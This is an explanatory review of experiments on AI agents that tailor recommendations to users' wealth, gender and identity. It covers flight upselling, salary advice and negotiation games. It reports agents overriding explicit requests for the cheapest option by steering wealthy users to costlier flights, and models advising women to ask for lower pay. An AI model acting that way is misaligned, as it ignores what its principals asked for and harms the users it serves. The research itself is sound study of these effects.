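When a user asks for the cheapest flight, the goal is clear. As Niloofar Mireshghallah, one of the study's authors, says in Science X's *Some AI agents use personal information to upsell wealthier individuals*, "knowing I can afford more should not change that goal". Flights are the clearest test because the corresponding insurance request, for the cheapest plan "covering basics", leaves the agent to judge what counts as basic.

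When asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. In one run the paper gives as an example, an agent that had read three emails about its user's finances recommended a $601 business-class ticket, although the user wanted the most affordable fare and the catalogue contained a $91 ticket.

The $208 is the difference between rich and poor users, though Priyanshu and colleagues at one point mistakenly describe it as the amount by which the recommendation exceeds the cheapest option. Each user's figure is an average over five recommended flights. Even a perfectly obedient agent would average more than $91, because only one of its five flights can be the cheapest. A better benchmark is the poor users' average of $128, which the same model achieved when given the same request.

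A single expensive flight on each list can't explain the gap either. Replacing a $91 ticket with the most expensive one, at $883, would raise the average price of five flights by only $158, so Gemini must have put more than one expensive flight on the typical wealthy user's list. The average doesn't show whether the cheapest flight still came first, which matters a great deal if the agent then books its top choice. The models rarely told wealthy users that they had weighed price against anything else.

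GPT-5 and Opus 4.8 followed the instruction much more closely, with gaps of $21 and $20. Opus's headline gap of $198 is an equally weighted average over the four requests. If the gap was $20 for the "cheapest" request and almost zero for the one with a price limit, the other two must have averaged nearly $390 (assuming that the breakdown by request comes from the same access condition). Opus apparently steered much more strongly when it had discretion. Gemini's gap, by contrast, was larger under the "cheapest" request than its $177 average over all four.

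The researchers suspect that an agent with a profile of its user judges "cheapest" relative to what it believes that person can comfortably afford. They didn't test this explanation, but the results of the fourth request fit it. "Under $200" doesn't depend on what the user can afford, and adding that limit brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of that reduction is arithmetic, because tickets started at $91 and an agent that respects a $200 limit can't produce a gap of more than $109.

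The published breakdown by request covers only flights and these three models. So the evidence that an agent will pick a much more expensive option when plainly asked for the cheapest comes from one fairly old model.

### Wealth in the inbox

An agent can learn from emails that its user is rich, even without a field labelled "income". In the email conditions, each inbox contains two messages for each of the five attributes. The rich and poor versions have the same subject lines but different text. Under "Your Annual Tax Filing", for example, one user has capital gains of $847,000 and another has wages of $31,400. When agents could open all ten emails, the flight gap was on average about a third as large as with the profile tool.

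Several models had a larger gap when they could open only two. These are the flight gaps for four of them:

| Emails the agent may open | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$2 | −$1 | $1 | −$11 |
| 2 | $248 | $175 | $68 | $80 |
| 4 | $122 | $129 | $53 | $79 |
| 6 | $111 | $112 | $37 | $84 |
| 8 | $67 | $83 | $17 | $85 |
| 10 | $59 | $91 | $23 | $87 |

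With a limit of two emails, Gemini 2.5 Flash opened both financial emails first in 97 percent of runs. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that this gave it a clear picture of the user's wealth, which further emails would have diluted.

Reading more emails makes a user's wealth less clear largely because the researchers varied the five attributes independently. Half of the users with large capital gains also have emails about preventing an eviction, and half live in a poor neighbourhood, where the newsletter email concerns a housing subsidy. An agent that keeps reading therefore finds more evidence that contradicts the tax return. In a real inbox, a person's taxes, job and address usually agree, and reading more would probably confirm that the user is rich. The result therefore gives no reason to think that full access is safer than partial access.

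The pattern doesn't hold in every case either. Qwen3.5-35B's gap hardly changed between two emails and ten. On insurance, Opus 4.8's gap was $134 with two emails, $266 with four and $115 with the full inbox. One possible reason is that an agent choosing insurance opens the health emails first and the financial ones later.

### Blocking the data

If agents misuse financial data, one remedy is to withhold it. When the profile tool blocked access to the user's finances, the flight gaps of all 13 models fell to between −$11 and +$17, and the insurance gaps fell to between −$14 and +$1 in the cells with usable data.

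Blocking the other attributes narrowed the gap much less, and sometimes widened it. With employment hidden, GPT-5.5's insurance gap rose 40 percent, from $122 to $171 a month. (The paper's text also gives the second figure as $151, but the $171 in its results table matches the 40 percent increase.) Opus 4.8's gap rose from $284 to $317 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from $217 to $246, while GPT-5-mini's fell from $124 to $105. The main significance tests compare each gap with zero, not with another gap, so the smaller changes may be noise.

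When Priyanshu and colleagues hid the financial attribute, the gap between wealthy and poor users practically disappeared. It had to, because none of the other attributes was correlated with the financial one. For example, half of the wealthy users were executives, and so were half of the poor ones, so an agent that recommended expensive flights to executives would have done so equally often in both groups. The experiment therefore doesn't support their conclusion that hiding individual attributes is not enough because agents can reconstruct wealth from whatever remains.

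The same independence may explain why hiding employment widened some gaps. For half of the wealthy users, the employment entry describes an hourly or entry-level worker. Hiding it removes a reason for the agent to think these users can't afford much.

Outside the experiment, job titles and addresses do predict wealth, so the conclusion may still be correct. If it is, blocking bank data would work less well than it did here. To test this, researchers could give users attributes that occur together as often as they do in the population, hide the financial one, and measure how much of the gap remains. The result matters for the remedy that the research team favours. According to Science X, Supriti Vijay argues that safeguards should restrict how agents use personal information as well as what they can access.

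### Richer shoppers in other experiments

Each user in *Et Tu, Brute?* makes a single request under a neutral system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). The agent therefore can't learn the user's budget from earlier conversation, and a shopping service might give its agent different instructions. According to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds*, OpenAI told Bloomberg that the version tested differs from its consumer shopping product. Anthropic and Google did not respond.

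Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with a different method in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*. They had 23 models act as the assistant on a flight-booking site, with a system prompt suggesting that they favour certain sponsoring airlines. Each model chose between a sponsored flight and a comparable one at roughly half the price. Details in the request, such as the user's occupation, hinted at the user's social status. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to high-status users 64.1 percent of the time and to low-status users 48.6 percent.

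The effect of status varied widely between models. DeepSeek-R1 recommended the sponsored flight 62 percentage points more often to high-status users, while for Claude 4.5 Opus the difference was only two points. Opus 4.8, a later model, had the largest gap in *Et Tu, Brute?*, but the two tasks differ too much to show that Opus got worse. Reasoning before answering didn't remove the difference. When models did so, they recommended the sponsored flight 17.5 points more often to high-status users and, less certainly, 9 points less often to low-status ones.

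*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on ten models that anyone can download. All ten recommended the sponsored flight more often to high-status users. Only three of the differences were individually significant, but if status had no effect, all ten differences would be in the same direction about once in 500 experiments.

They also varied wealth in steps, which helps with a weakness of *Et Tu, Brute?*, where users are either rich or living paycheck to paycheck. With a 10 percent commission, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, recommended the sponsored flight 10 percent of the time to a user with $500, 70 percent to one with $5,000, 84 percent to one with $50,000 and 88 percent to one with $200,000. Changing the commission made little difference. Most of the rise occurs between $500 and $5,000. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 in the main version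 of the experiment, so this step separates users who could not afford it from users who could.

Comparing only rich and poor users mixes two possible effects. Part of the price gap may come from agents not recommending things poor users can't afford, and part from agents selling rich users more than they need. Adding middle-income users to the experiment in *Et Tu, Brute?* would show whether they also get more expensive recommendations than anonymous users.

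Maier and colleagues also tested defences that a user could type into the prompt. The most effective was to ask for a neutral comparison table of all the flights and then for the cheapest acceptable one. This cut the rate of sponsored recommendations from 46.9 to 1.0 percent across the ten models, and from 53 percent to zero across GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. When told only to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, GPT-4o still recommended the sponsored one 13 percent of the time. These models had only two flights to compare, and nobody has shown that a table would have helped the wealthy users of Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose agent had 200 to search.

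Hints about a user's taste can affect a model's choices much as wealth does. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) uses models' travel choices to estimate how much extra they would pay for particular features. The amounts became extreme when the prompt suggested that the user liked expensive options.

The closest test on newer models is *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (Chen, Weng and Moro, 2026), which had five models, including GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, choose ten restaurants from a fixed list of 100 real ones. The models chose for neighbourhoods in five American cities and for 320 invented users who differed in age, sex, place of residence and income. Prices at the recommended restaurants rose with users' income across five levels. Customers spent 116.8 percent more per transaction at the restaurants recommended to people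 earning over $200,000 than at those recommended to people earning under $25,000. The list gave only names and addresses, so the models had to guess which restaurants were expensive, whereas the agents in *Et Tu, Brute?* could see every price.

Chen and colleagues then stated the same budget for every user and set it high enough to cover almost any restaurant on the list. The richest users' recommendations still cost about $13 more per transaction than the poorest users', so ability to pay can't explain the whole difference. But stating a generous budget doesn't indicate that the user wants to save money, so this is a weaker test than asking for the cheapest option. The figures also average over all five models, three of them older, so they don't show whether income affects the newer two models' recommendations any less.

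## Do models give women and men different salary advice?

Most of the models researchers have tested tell men to ask for higher salaries than equally qualified women, with gaps of about $800 to almost $16,000 a year. One exception among recent experiments is Heierli and de Spindler's *The Same Email, Signed Differently* (2026), in which three models wrote salary emails on applicants' behalf and asked for practically the same pay for women as for men.

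A wealthy traveller may want a more expensive flight, but few people of either gender want a lower salary. There could still be a tactical reason to suggest a lower opening figure to a woman, for example if employers are likely to react badly to women who negotiate. All these experiments measure the figure that the model recommends or writes down, and none tracks an applicant's real negotiation.

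American users send ChatGPT nearly 3 million messages a day about pay, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and the price of work* (2026). About a quarter are only requests for a calculation, such as converting an hourly wage to a yearly one. Another 11 percent are about a particular role at a particular company, which is close to what the experiments below simulate.

### Gender compared with everything else in the prompt

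The earliest of the four main experiments dates from June 2024. In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025) tested four versions of ChatGPT. Newer models have long since surpassed them, so the dollar amounts are out of date. The design is still useful because it varied several factors at once, which lets readers compare the effect of gender with the effects of the others.

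In each prompt, Google is about to hire a recent graduate as a programme manager in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the user wants a single dollar figure for an opening offer. The user is the graduate in half of the prompts and the hiring manager in the other half. The researchers also varied the graduate's pronouns, university and degree subject, which made 7,600 prompts. They sent each prompt 13 times to each version, for 98,800 answers per version.

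The table shows the average gap between "he" and "she" for each version. A positive number means a higher figure for men. The last column shows how much more the models recommended when the employee asked than when the employer did.

| ChatGPT version | Gap when the employee asks | Gap when the employer asks | Employee's figure minus employer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | $847 | $331 | $4,321 |
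| GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | $783 | −$339 | $13,369 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | $1,324 | $132 | $22,907 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | $809 | −$551 | $22,357 |

All four gaps in the first column are statistically significant, but they amount to only about 1 percent of salary. None of the gaps in the second column is significant. The other effects are much larger. For an employee, GPT-4o recommended $34,028 more than the oldest version did. The paper's text gives this difference as $20,197, which is still 15 times the largest gender gap. GPT-4 Turbo recommended $20,502 less to literature graduates than to people who named no subject. Naming Harvard raised the recommendation by between $5,198 and $8,090, and three of the four versions recommended more to graduates of Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter novels, than to people who named no university.

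A small gap can matter more than a large one if it is harder to justify. A model can reasonably suggest a lower opening offer to an employer, who is a different principal with the opposite interest, and many people would accept that a degree subject affects pay. Nobody has a comparable justification for the $1,324 gap, and a woman could not have avoided a gap by switching between these four versions, because each of them had one.

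The reason the gap disappeared when the employer asked is less clear, because the form of the gender cue changed along with the person asking. The employee's prompt contained a separate sentence, "My pronouns are she/her", while the employer's referred to the graduate as "she". In all four versions, women who included the pronoun sentence got a higher average figure than users who left it out, though the difference was clear only for the two GPT-3.5 versions. The increase was larger for men who included it, which produced the gap.

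### A headline built on two answers

In July 2025, the press reported a much larger gap. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025), ChatGPT's o3 model told a woman to request $280,000 and a man with an otherwise identical prompt to request $400,000. Ivan Yamshchikov, an AI professor in Würzburg who supplied the screenshots, said, "The difference in the prompts is two letters".

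The article presented these answers as an example from *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* by Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), a study Yamshchikov co-wrote. But that study did not test o3, and two answers are too few to estimate a gap. Birchtree's *Another good study with questionable reporting on LLMs* reran the prompt on o3 once for each gender, and the woman got the higher figure. The rerun is also too small to show a gap, because a model whose answers vary by tens of thousands of dollars will produce large differences in both directions.

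Sorokovikova and colleagues asked four models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 Plus) what salary a user should request for a specialist's job in Denver. The prompt stated the user's sex, ethnicity or migrant status. The researchers covered five fields, including law and engineering, at junior and senior levels, and collected 30 answers for each combination.

The researchers found significant differences in 111 of 400 comparisons between personas. If the personas made no difference, about 20 would be significant by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold. For each combination of model, field and level, the researchers made one comparison between women and men, six between ethnic groups and three between types of migrant. Only 40 of the 400 comparisons therefore concern gender, so the 111 is not a count of gender gaps. The charts show substantially lower figures for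 women in some combinations, but the researchers did not calculate an overall gender gap in dollars.

In their most lopsided result, the models recommended a significantly higher salary to a "male Asian expatriate" than to a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons. The researchers had built these personas by combining the traits with the highest and lowest average salaries in the first round, so a wide difference was likely. The result also doesn't show how much of the difference is due to gender. A model might reasonably assume that a refugee has less local work experience than an expatriate, and the prompt gave no work history.

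### Larger gaps from names and pronouns

The strongest evidence that newer models favour men comes from two experiments on American job negotiations that Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) report in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*. For the first, they modelled their prompts on questions that mid-level and senior professionals had asked an AI negotiation coach during executive courses. The candidate stated their gender, was 35 or 45 years old, and worked as a marketing manager, an IT manager or a management consultant. Across 6,000 open-ended answers, the suggested salaries averaged $2,408 more for men than for women, with a margin of error of about $300. The average was higher for men in all six combinations of age and occupation.

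In the second experiment, only first names and matching pronouns indicated gender. The researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to select a favorable result afterwards. They used several names for each gender, all stereotypically White, and collected 20,000 answers from each of four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every model recommended significantly higher salary targets for men, with a gap of $1,594 for Llama and $15,915 for Claude.

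The average gap across the four models was $5,820, but Claude accounts for most of it. Because each model gave the same number of answers, the average for the other three is easy to work out:

$$\frac{4 \times 5{,}820 - 15{,}915}{3} = 2{,}455$$

Born and colleagues warn against relying on their overall average. The safer conclusion is that four models from four companies all favoured men, but by very different amounts.

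The models also gave men wider salary ranges to negotiate within. The difference in width ranged from $919 to $6,892, depending on the model. Claude's was the largest, with ranges $60,596 wide for men and $53,704 wide for women. Born and colleagues interpret this as advice to men to be more flexible. The wider ranges may instead result from men's higher targets, because a model that adds and subtracts a fixed percentage will give a wider range around a larger number.

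### Childcare for her, equity for him

The models also gave women and men different advice about what to negotiate besides salary. In the open-ended experiment, advice to women contained 80 percent of the mentions of childcare support and 69 percent of those of parental leave. Advice to men contained 89 percent of the mentions of client engagement and 61 percent of those of stock options. These percentages do not show how common each piece of advice was. If childcare support had been mentioned only ten times, eight of them in advice to women, the figure would still be 80 percent.

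The second experiment avoids this problem because every model had to rank the same 25 employment terms. The results are odds ratios, where 1 means that gender made no difference, a higher number means that the models gave the term more priority for women, and a lower number means that they gave it more priority for men. Remote or hybrid work scored 2.32, parental leave 2.26 and flexible hours 1.61. Stock options scored 0.61, relocation assistance 0.63, and severance packages and salary increases about 0.74. Ten terms ranked significantly higher for women and fourteen for men. Only wellness programmes showed no clear difference.

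The 24 findings are not independent, because in a ranking one term can rise only if another falls. A model that moves parental leave and remote work to the top of a woman's list has to move stock options and pay rises down. But the order does follow a pattern. Born and colleagues had 500 American adults rate how strongly each term suggests a family's caregiver or its breadwinner. Although the prompts didn't mention children or a partner, the more a term suggested caregiving, the more the models tended to prioritise it for women. The correlation was 0.71 in magnitude, where 1 would be a perfect match.

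A woman who follows this advice could lose money even if her salary target were the same as a man's, since she may never ask about equity. This would also be harder for her to notice than a low salary target, which she could check against a published pay scale, because a suggestion to ask about flexible hours seems sensible on its own.

### Stating gender or implying it

Developers train models to respond carefully to protected traits such as sex and race. A model may therefore show less bias when a user states her gender than when she gives only her name, in which case a test with explicit labels would miss part of the problem. Born and colleagues' results are weak evidence for this idea. They found a gap of $2,408 for stated gender and $5,820 for names and pronouns, but the two experiments used different prompts, and the larger figure depends on Claude. The other three models' average gap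 for names and pronouns was $2,455, almost the same as the gap for stated gender.

A proper comparison of stated and name-only cues would use the same prompts and models for both. Young and Matthews (2026) did this for medicine in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* They gave four models six descriptions of patients in acute pain and either stated the patient's race and sex or gave only a name. Neither version produced a difference that remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. But the experiment was too small to rule out sizeable differences in opioid prescriptions, and its results may not apply to salary advice.

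Young and Matthews also summarise a study by Tonneau and colleagues, who tested 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group can change both the size and the direction of the measured bias. So researchers can't use the gap for "I am a woman" to estimate the gap for "Emily", or use either one to estimate the gap when a model has to infer gender from a user's writing.

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested that third kind of cue. They added the same salary question to the end of 8,011 conversations that 1,396 real people had held with chatbots. Llama 3 recommended slightly higher starting salaries to women than to men, the opposite of the usual direction. The largest differences between any of the groups they compared were just over $400. The researchers could not assign gender to real people at random, so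 the women may have chosen different topics from the men. Some users may also have mentioned their gender. The result is therefore weaker evidence about gender itself than a principal swap would give, but it suggests that the large gaps from names and pronouns may not appear when a conversation gives only faint clues to gender.

### Drafted emails without a gap

Heierli and de Spindler had the model act for the applicant instead of advising them. A recruiter asked for a realistic annual salary range, and the model wrote a short reply signed with the applicant's name. The applicants were senior data analysts and senior project managers, in jobs that required five to seven years' experience. Half of the prompts were in English for the British market and half in German for the Swiss market. Only the applicant's name indicated gender, and each language had four female and four male names.

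Three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) wrote 2,880 replies, 30 for each combination of model, language, job and name. The midpoint of the salary range was on average £128 higher for men in Britain and 97 francs higher for men in Switzerland, and chance could easily produce differences that small. The widths of the ranges did not differ significantly either.

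The choice of model mattered far more. In English, Claude's average midpoint was about £76,500 and GPT's about £85,000. In German, the two averages were roughly 127,300 and 136,200 francs. An applicant who used Claude would therefore have asked for about £8,500 less than one who used GPT, whatever name was at the bottom of the email. (In a second stage, the researchers had the models judge the finished emails under swapped names.)

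### Two results for the same model

Born and colleagues' second experiment and the email experiment took place in the same year and had one model in common, yet one found large gaps and the other found none. They differ in almost everything else:

| | Advice experiment | Email experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Recommend a target salary and a range | Write a reply that gives a realistic range |
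| Cue | First name and matching pronouns | Name for the signature |
| Market | United States | Britain and German-speaking Switzerland |
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite preview |
| Answers | 80,000 | 2,880 |
| Men's advantage | $1,594 to $15,915, depending on the model | £128 and 97 francs |

**Statistical power.** Although the email experiment had 28 times fewer answers, it was probably large enough to detect a gap. The average difference across the two markets was about 113 (treating pounds and francs alike), and Heierli and de Spindler report a p-value of 0.565. This means that if gender had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large in 56.5 percent of such experiments. These figures imply a standard error of roughly 200, so a true average gap of more than about 500 pounds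 or francs would be hard to reconcile with the data. That is half a percent of the average salary in the emails, so the experiment should have detected even a gap the size of the one Geiger and colleagues found in 2024.

Gaps in opposite directions could still cancel out in an average over three models. But if Claude had asked for £10,000 less for women in Britain, the other two models would each have had to ask for nearly £5,000 more for the average gap to be £128. Heierli and de Spindler describe the gender gaps as smaller than the differences between models. They could have missed a modest gap in one model, but almost certainly not one as large as Claude's $15,915.

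**The experiment used only four names per gender.** If one of the male names suggested a junior applicant, it could lower the men's average and hide a real gap. The estimate of 500 above also treats every email as independent, but the emails in each language reuse the same eight names, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger. Still, to hide a gap, the effects of the names would have had to offset it almost exactly in both languages. That could have hidden a gap of several hundred pounds, but is unlikely to have hidden one of many thousands.

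The choice of models can't fully explain the difference between the advice and email experiments, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 took part in both and had the largest gap in the advice experiment. It may explain part of the difference for GPT and Gemini, since the two experiments used different versions of those models.

**The market.** Models may have learned a stronger link between gender and pay from American sources than from British or Swiss ones. Nobody has tested this for salary advice with everything else held constant. The British emails were in English and also showed no gap, so language alone does not explain the difference. Large effects of identity also occur outside America. *RupeeBias* (2026) tested nine models on pay and prices in India's technology sector and found that answers to otherwise identical prompts differed by an average of 20.2 percent when the stated identity changed.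 That average covers six kinds of identity, so it does not show the effect of gender alone. The experiments also involved different occupations, which makes the effect of the market harder to isolate.

**Advice or a drafted email.** This is the most plausible explanation, though the evidence for it is indirect. A request for a "target" leaves the model to judge how ambitious a candidate should be, and ideas about gender can influence that judgement. A request for a "realistic" range is closer to a factual question about what the job pays, which models can answer very accurately. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.4 for average American wages by occupation and told it to use an official source, its answers were off by $101 on average. Similarly, most of the capable shopping agents treated rich and poor users almost alike once the request contained a fixed price limit.

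There is also evidence against this explanation, since changing the format doesn't always change the gap between groups. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* switched its questions from ratings to rankings, and separately reworded the instructions, and detected no change in how five models treated Black and White names. However, its models were judging applicants, and the changes were smaller than the step from advising a person to writing in their name.

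The task also changes how the prompt signals gender. An adviser's prompt may call the candidate "she" several times, whereas an applicant's email is in the first person and needs no such pronoun. In the email experiment, the only cue was a name, which might have had little effect on the model's output until the signature. Geiger and colleagues' results suggest that such details matter, since the same four versions of ChatGPT showed a gap with only one of the two prompts.

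Statistical power, the number of names and the choice of model therefore can't explain the disagreement about Claude. The remaining possible explanations are the task, the cue, the market and the occupation. One more experiment could separate the effects of the first three. It would use Claude Sonnet 4.6, one occupation and one set of names, and would independently vary whether the model recommends a target or drafts a reply, whether the prompt includes pronouns, and whether the job is in America or Britain. The smallest gap in the advice experiment was 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers spread). To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap that small, each of the eight versions would need about 800 answers per gender, or 12,800 in total, which is less than a sixth of what Born and colleagues collected.

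Until someone runs this experiment, the email result should only partly reassure women who use these models. Many applicants will ask what salary to aim for before they ask for help with the wording. If the model suggests a lower target to women, their emails will ask for less even if it drafts equally well for women and men.

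## Do agents that bargain for different people settle at different prices?

Nobody appears to have published a clean test of this question. In most similar experiments, the model plays a man, a woman or a menacing stranger instead of bargaining on that person's behalf. In others, researchers changed the language of the negotiation but not the person being represented. The clearest price difference comes from a 2026 experiment in which sellers who urgently needed cash settled for less, but that need is itself a good reason to accept a lower price.

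Haggling gives an agent more opportunities for unequal treatment than recommending a flight does, because at every turn it decides whether to keep its offer, change it or accept the other side's. If the hatchback agent raises its bid by $150 a turn for a rich user and by $100 a turn for a poor one, the two bids are $400 apart after eight turns, although no single step looks unusual.

### Knowing who is on the other side

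In *Evaluating Fairness in LLM Negotiator Agents via Economic Games Using Multi-Agent Systems*, Khaki and Choi (2026) had GPT-4 Turbo play a buyer–seller game as White, Black, Asian and Latino men and women. A player knew the other's gender and race in some games but not in others. Both buyers and sellers made more profit when they had this information.

In the two-by-two design, this finding concerns what the counterparty knows rather than what the agent knows. When a seller profits from knowing that the buyer is a Latina woman, the buyer is worse off, but her own agent may have bargained exactly as it would for anyone else. A principal swap would test whether it did, unlike a comparison of aware and blind games.

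Sellers can profit from knowing who a buyer is without charging one group more than another. Suppose that sellers make $10 a sale when they don't know the buyer's identity. If they make $12 from every buyer whose identity they know, the knowledge is worth $2 and all groups pay the same. If they make $11 from men and $13 from women, the knowledge is still worth $2 on average, but women pay $2 more than men. Any extra detail about a buyer might also change how a model bargains, so an experimenter can check for this by telling some sellers an irrelevant fact, such as the buyer's eye colour.

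Khaki and Choi also gave some buyers a second persona meant to improve their bargaining, and found that it could reduce the biases. They suggest that underrepresented groups could use such prompts to get fairer outcomes. But anyone can use the same prompt, so the gap would narrow only if the persona helped disadvantaged buyers more than others, or if others didn't use it. GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, and many generations of models have followed.

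Principal-swap experiments also have to compare buyers with buyers and sellers with sellers, because models don't bargain equally well in both roles. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), a seller whose cost was 40 faced a buyer willing to pay up to 60. Most pairs of models settled below the midpoint of 50, so buyers usually got the better deal, and GPT-4 paid only 41 on average as the buyer. Newer models tend to do better as sellers. Twelve of the 13 models in *TERMS-Bench* (2026) gained more surplus in that role, and Claude Opus 4.7 showed the largest difference. It also reached fewer of the possible deals as a seller, so part of its advantage came from rejecting offers it would have accepted as a buyer.

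### Playing a person and representing one

The players in Khaki and Choi's games have a gender and race of their own, whereas an agent in a principal swap has a client who does. The prompts can look almost the same:

- "You are Kelly, a woman who is buying a used car."
- "You are buying a used car on behalf of Kelly, a woman."

With the first prompt, the model's task includes bargaining as Kelly would. If the model has learned to associate women with softer bargaining, it is following the prompt when it plays Kelly as a softer bargainer, even though the stereotype is objectionable. How Kelly would haggle doesn't matter with the second prompt, because the task is to get her a good price.

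A gap found with the first prompt is therefore a poor guide to the second. It might disappear when the model stops imitating Kelly, and representing a client could create a gap that doesn't appear in role-play. For example, a model playing a millionaire may haggle hard because it associates wealth with toughness, yet accept the first decent price for a millionaire client to whom $400 hardly matters. An experimenter could test this by running both prompts with the same model, car and seller, and comparing the two gaps.

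Personas can affect bargaining. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) gave models personalities such as competitive or cunning, which changed the sale price. Demographic personas also influence how agents treat each other. In *From Single to Societal* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy differed by at most 2.2 percentage points between gender personas, while the trust other agents placed in those personas differed by up to 10.8 points. That experiment didn't measure prices, but an agent that others trust less may have more trouble selling a car.

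*GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns* (2024) describes an early experiment in which the model advised a person on dividing a sum of money. The experiment varied the person's age and gender, but the person needed only a single proposal, so the model did not have to bargain.

### Status and gender in games about splitting money

The experiments on status and gender mostly use the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

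In *Kiss up, Kick down*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku pictures of fantasy characters and told them to negotiate as those characters. The researchers had generated 5,185 of these pictures, and the models rated how aggressive each character looked from 1 to 7. Weapons, visible teeth and covered faces raised the rating, while smiles and white clothes lowered it.

In the first experiment, the opponent followed a script and accepted every proposal. The models demanded roughly $63 on average. GPT-4o demanded about $0.86 more for itself, and Haiku about $1.66 more, for each additional point of aggressiveness in its own avatar. But models with aggressive avatars were also more likely to accept a quarter of the money when the opponent offered it, whereas earlier research had found the opposite in people.

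In the second experiment, two copies of a model played each other and each could see both avatars. The table shows how much GPT-4o demanded for itself on average:

| GPT-4o's own avatar | Opponent looks mild (1) | Opponent looks aggressive (7) |
|---|---|---|
| Mild (1) | $57.11 | $51.77 |
| Aggressive (7) | $68.90 | $63.77 |

GPT-4o demanded about $12 more when its own avatar looked aggressive and about $5 less when its opponent's did. Neither effect depended on the other avatar. Haiku's demands depended only on its own avatar, except after a rejection, when it also asked aggressive-looking opponents for slightly less.

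Sun and colleagues varied how threatening a character looked, not its rank, although their title suggests that models flatter superiors and bully inferiors. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) tests rank more directly. One agent tried to persuade another, and every model tested was more persuasive when it had the higher status. With Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, the success rate rose from 25.0 to 30.9 percent. The effect was smaller for larger models such as GPT-5. If it carries over to prices, an important client could get better deals because the other side knows who they are, even if their own agent works no harder for them.

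*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) tested gender by having Gemma-7B, a small Google model, play the ultimatum game as Joseph (he/him) or Kelly (she/her). The sum to divide ranged from 2 to 10 units, with 100 runs of each version. Average offers stayed between 46 and 48 percent of the sum in every combination of male and female players.

The lowest offer the model would usually accept averaged 1.52 units when it played a man and 1.46 when it played a woman, a tiny difference in a game where offers come in whole units. With no assigned gender, the threshold was close to 1, so adding a name and pronouns changed it far more than switching their gender did. ChatGPT's salary advice showed a similar pattern, with higher average figures for both men and women who stated their pronouns than for users who didn't.

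Neither of these ultimatum-game experiments shows how an agent would bargain for a client. In both, the model itself plays the character with the trait, and the players divide a sum of money rather than negotiate the price of a car that has a market value.

### Language in place of nationality

No experiment comparable to these appears to have varied a client's nationality. The nearest substitute is language. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran 4,320 games in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati, pairing four older models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku) in every possible order. For the Indian languages, they added the instruction "You speak and bargain only in [language]. Negotiate accordingly." The rules, payoffs and model settings stayed the same.

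The buyer–seller game is the most relevant one here. Its two sides had a surplus of 20 units to divide.

| Language | Games that ended in a deal | Seller's average surplus | Buyer's average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.1% | 7.12 | 12.88 |
| Gujarati | 98.8% | 7.93 | 12.07 |
| Hindi | 100% | 8.22 | 11.78 |
| Punjabi | 99.4% | 8.17 | 11.83 |

Sellers did slightly better in the Indian languages, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of language on price, though. Judging by how widely the results varied, the true difference between Hindi and English could be anywhere from about 1 unit in the buyer's favour to 3 units (15 percent of the surplus) in the seller's. Much of the variation comes from the choice of models, since GPT-4o captured nearly all the surplus as an English-speaking seller and GPT-3.5 captured almost none.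 Comparing languages separately within each pair of models would make a smaller effect easier to detect.

Language changed how the models played the ultimatum game. First offers averaged 43.31 units in English and 37.96 in Punjabi. Players accepted 93.1 percent of proposals in English, compared with 84.4 percent in Gujarati and 86.7 percent in Punjabi. Yet final payoffs in the Indian languages did not differ significantly from those in English. Rewording the instruction, or writing it in the target language, did not change the main pattern.

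Even a large effect of language would not show how agents treat people from different countries, because the instruction doesn't include a country and the language doesn't identify one. Punjabi is common in both India and Pakistan, and many Indians would use an English-speaking agent. Models may also bargain worse in some languages because they have learned from less text in those languages. When both sides switch language together, the experimenter can't tell whether the buyer's agent or the seller's caused the change. A test of nationality would keep the whole negotiation in English and tell the agent only that its client is, say, Indian or Canadian.

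### Concessions turn by turn

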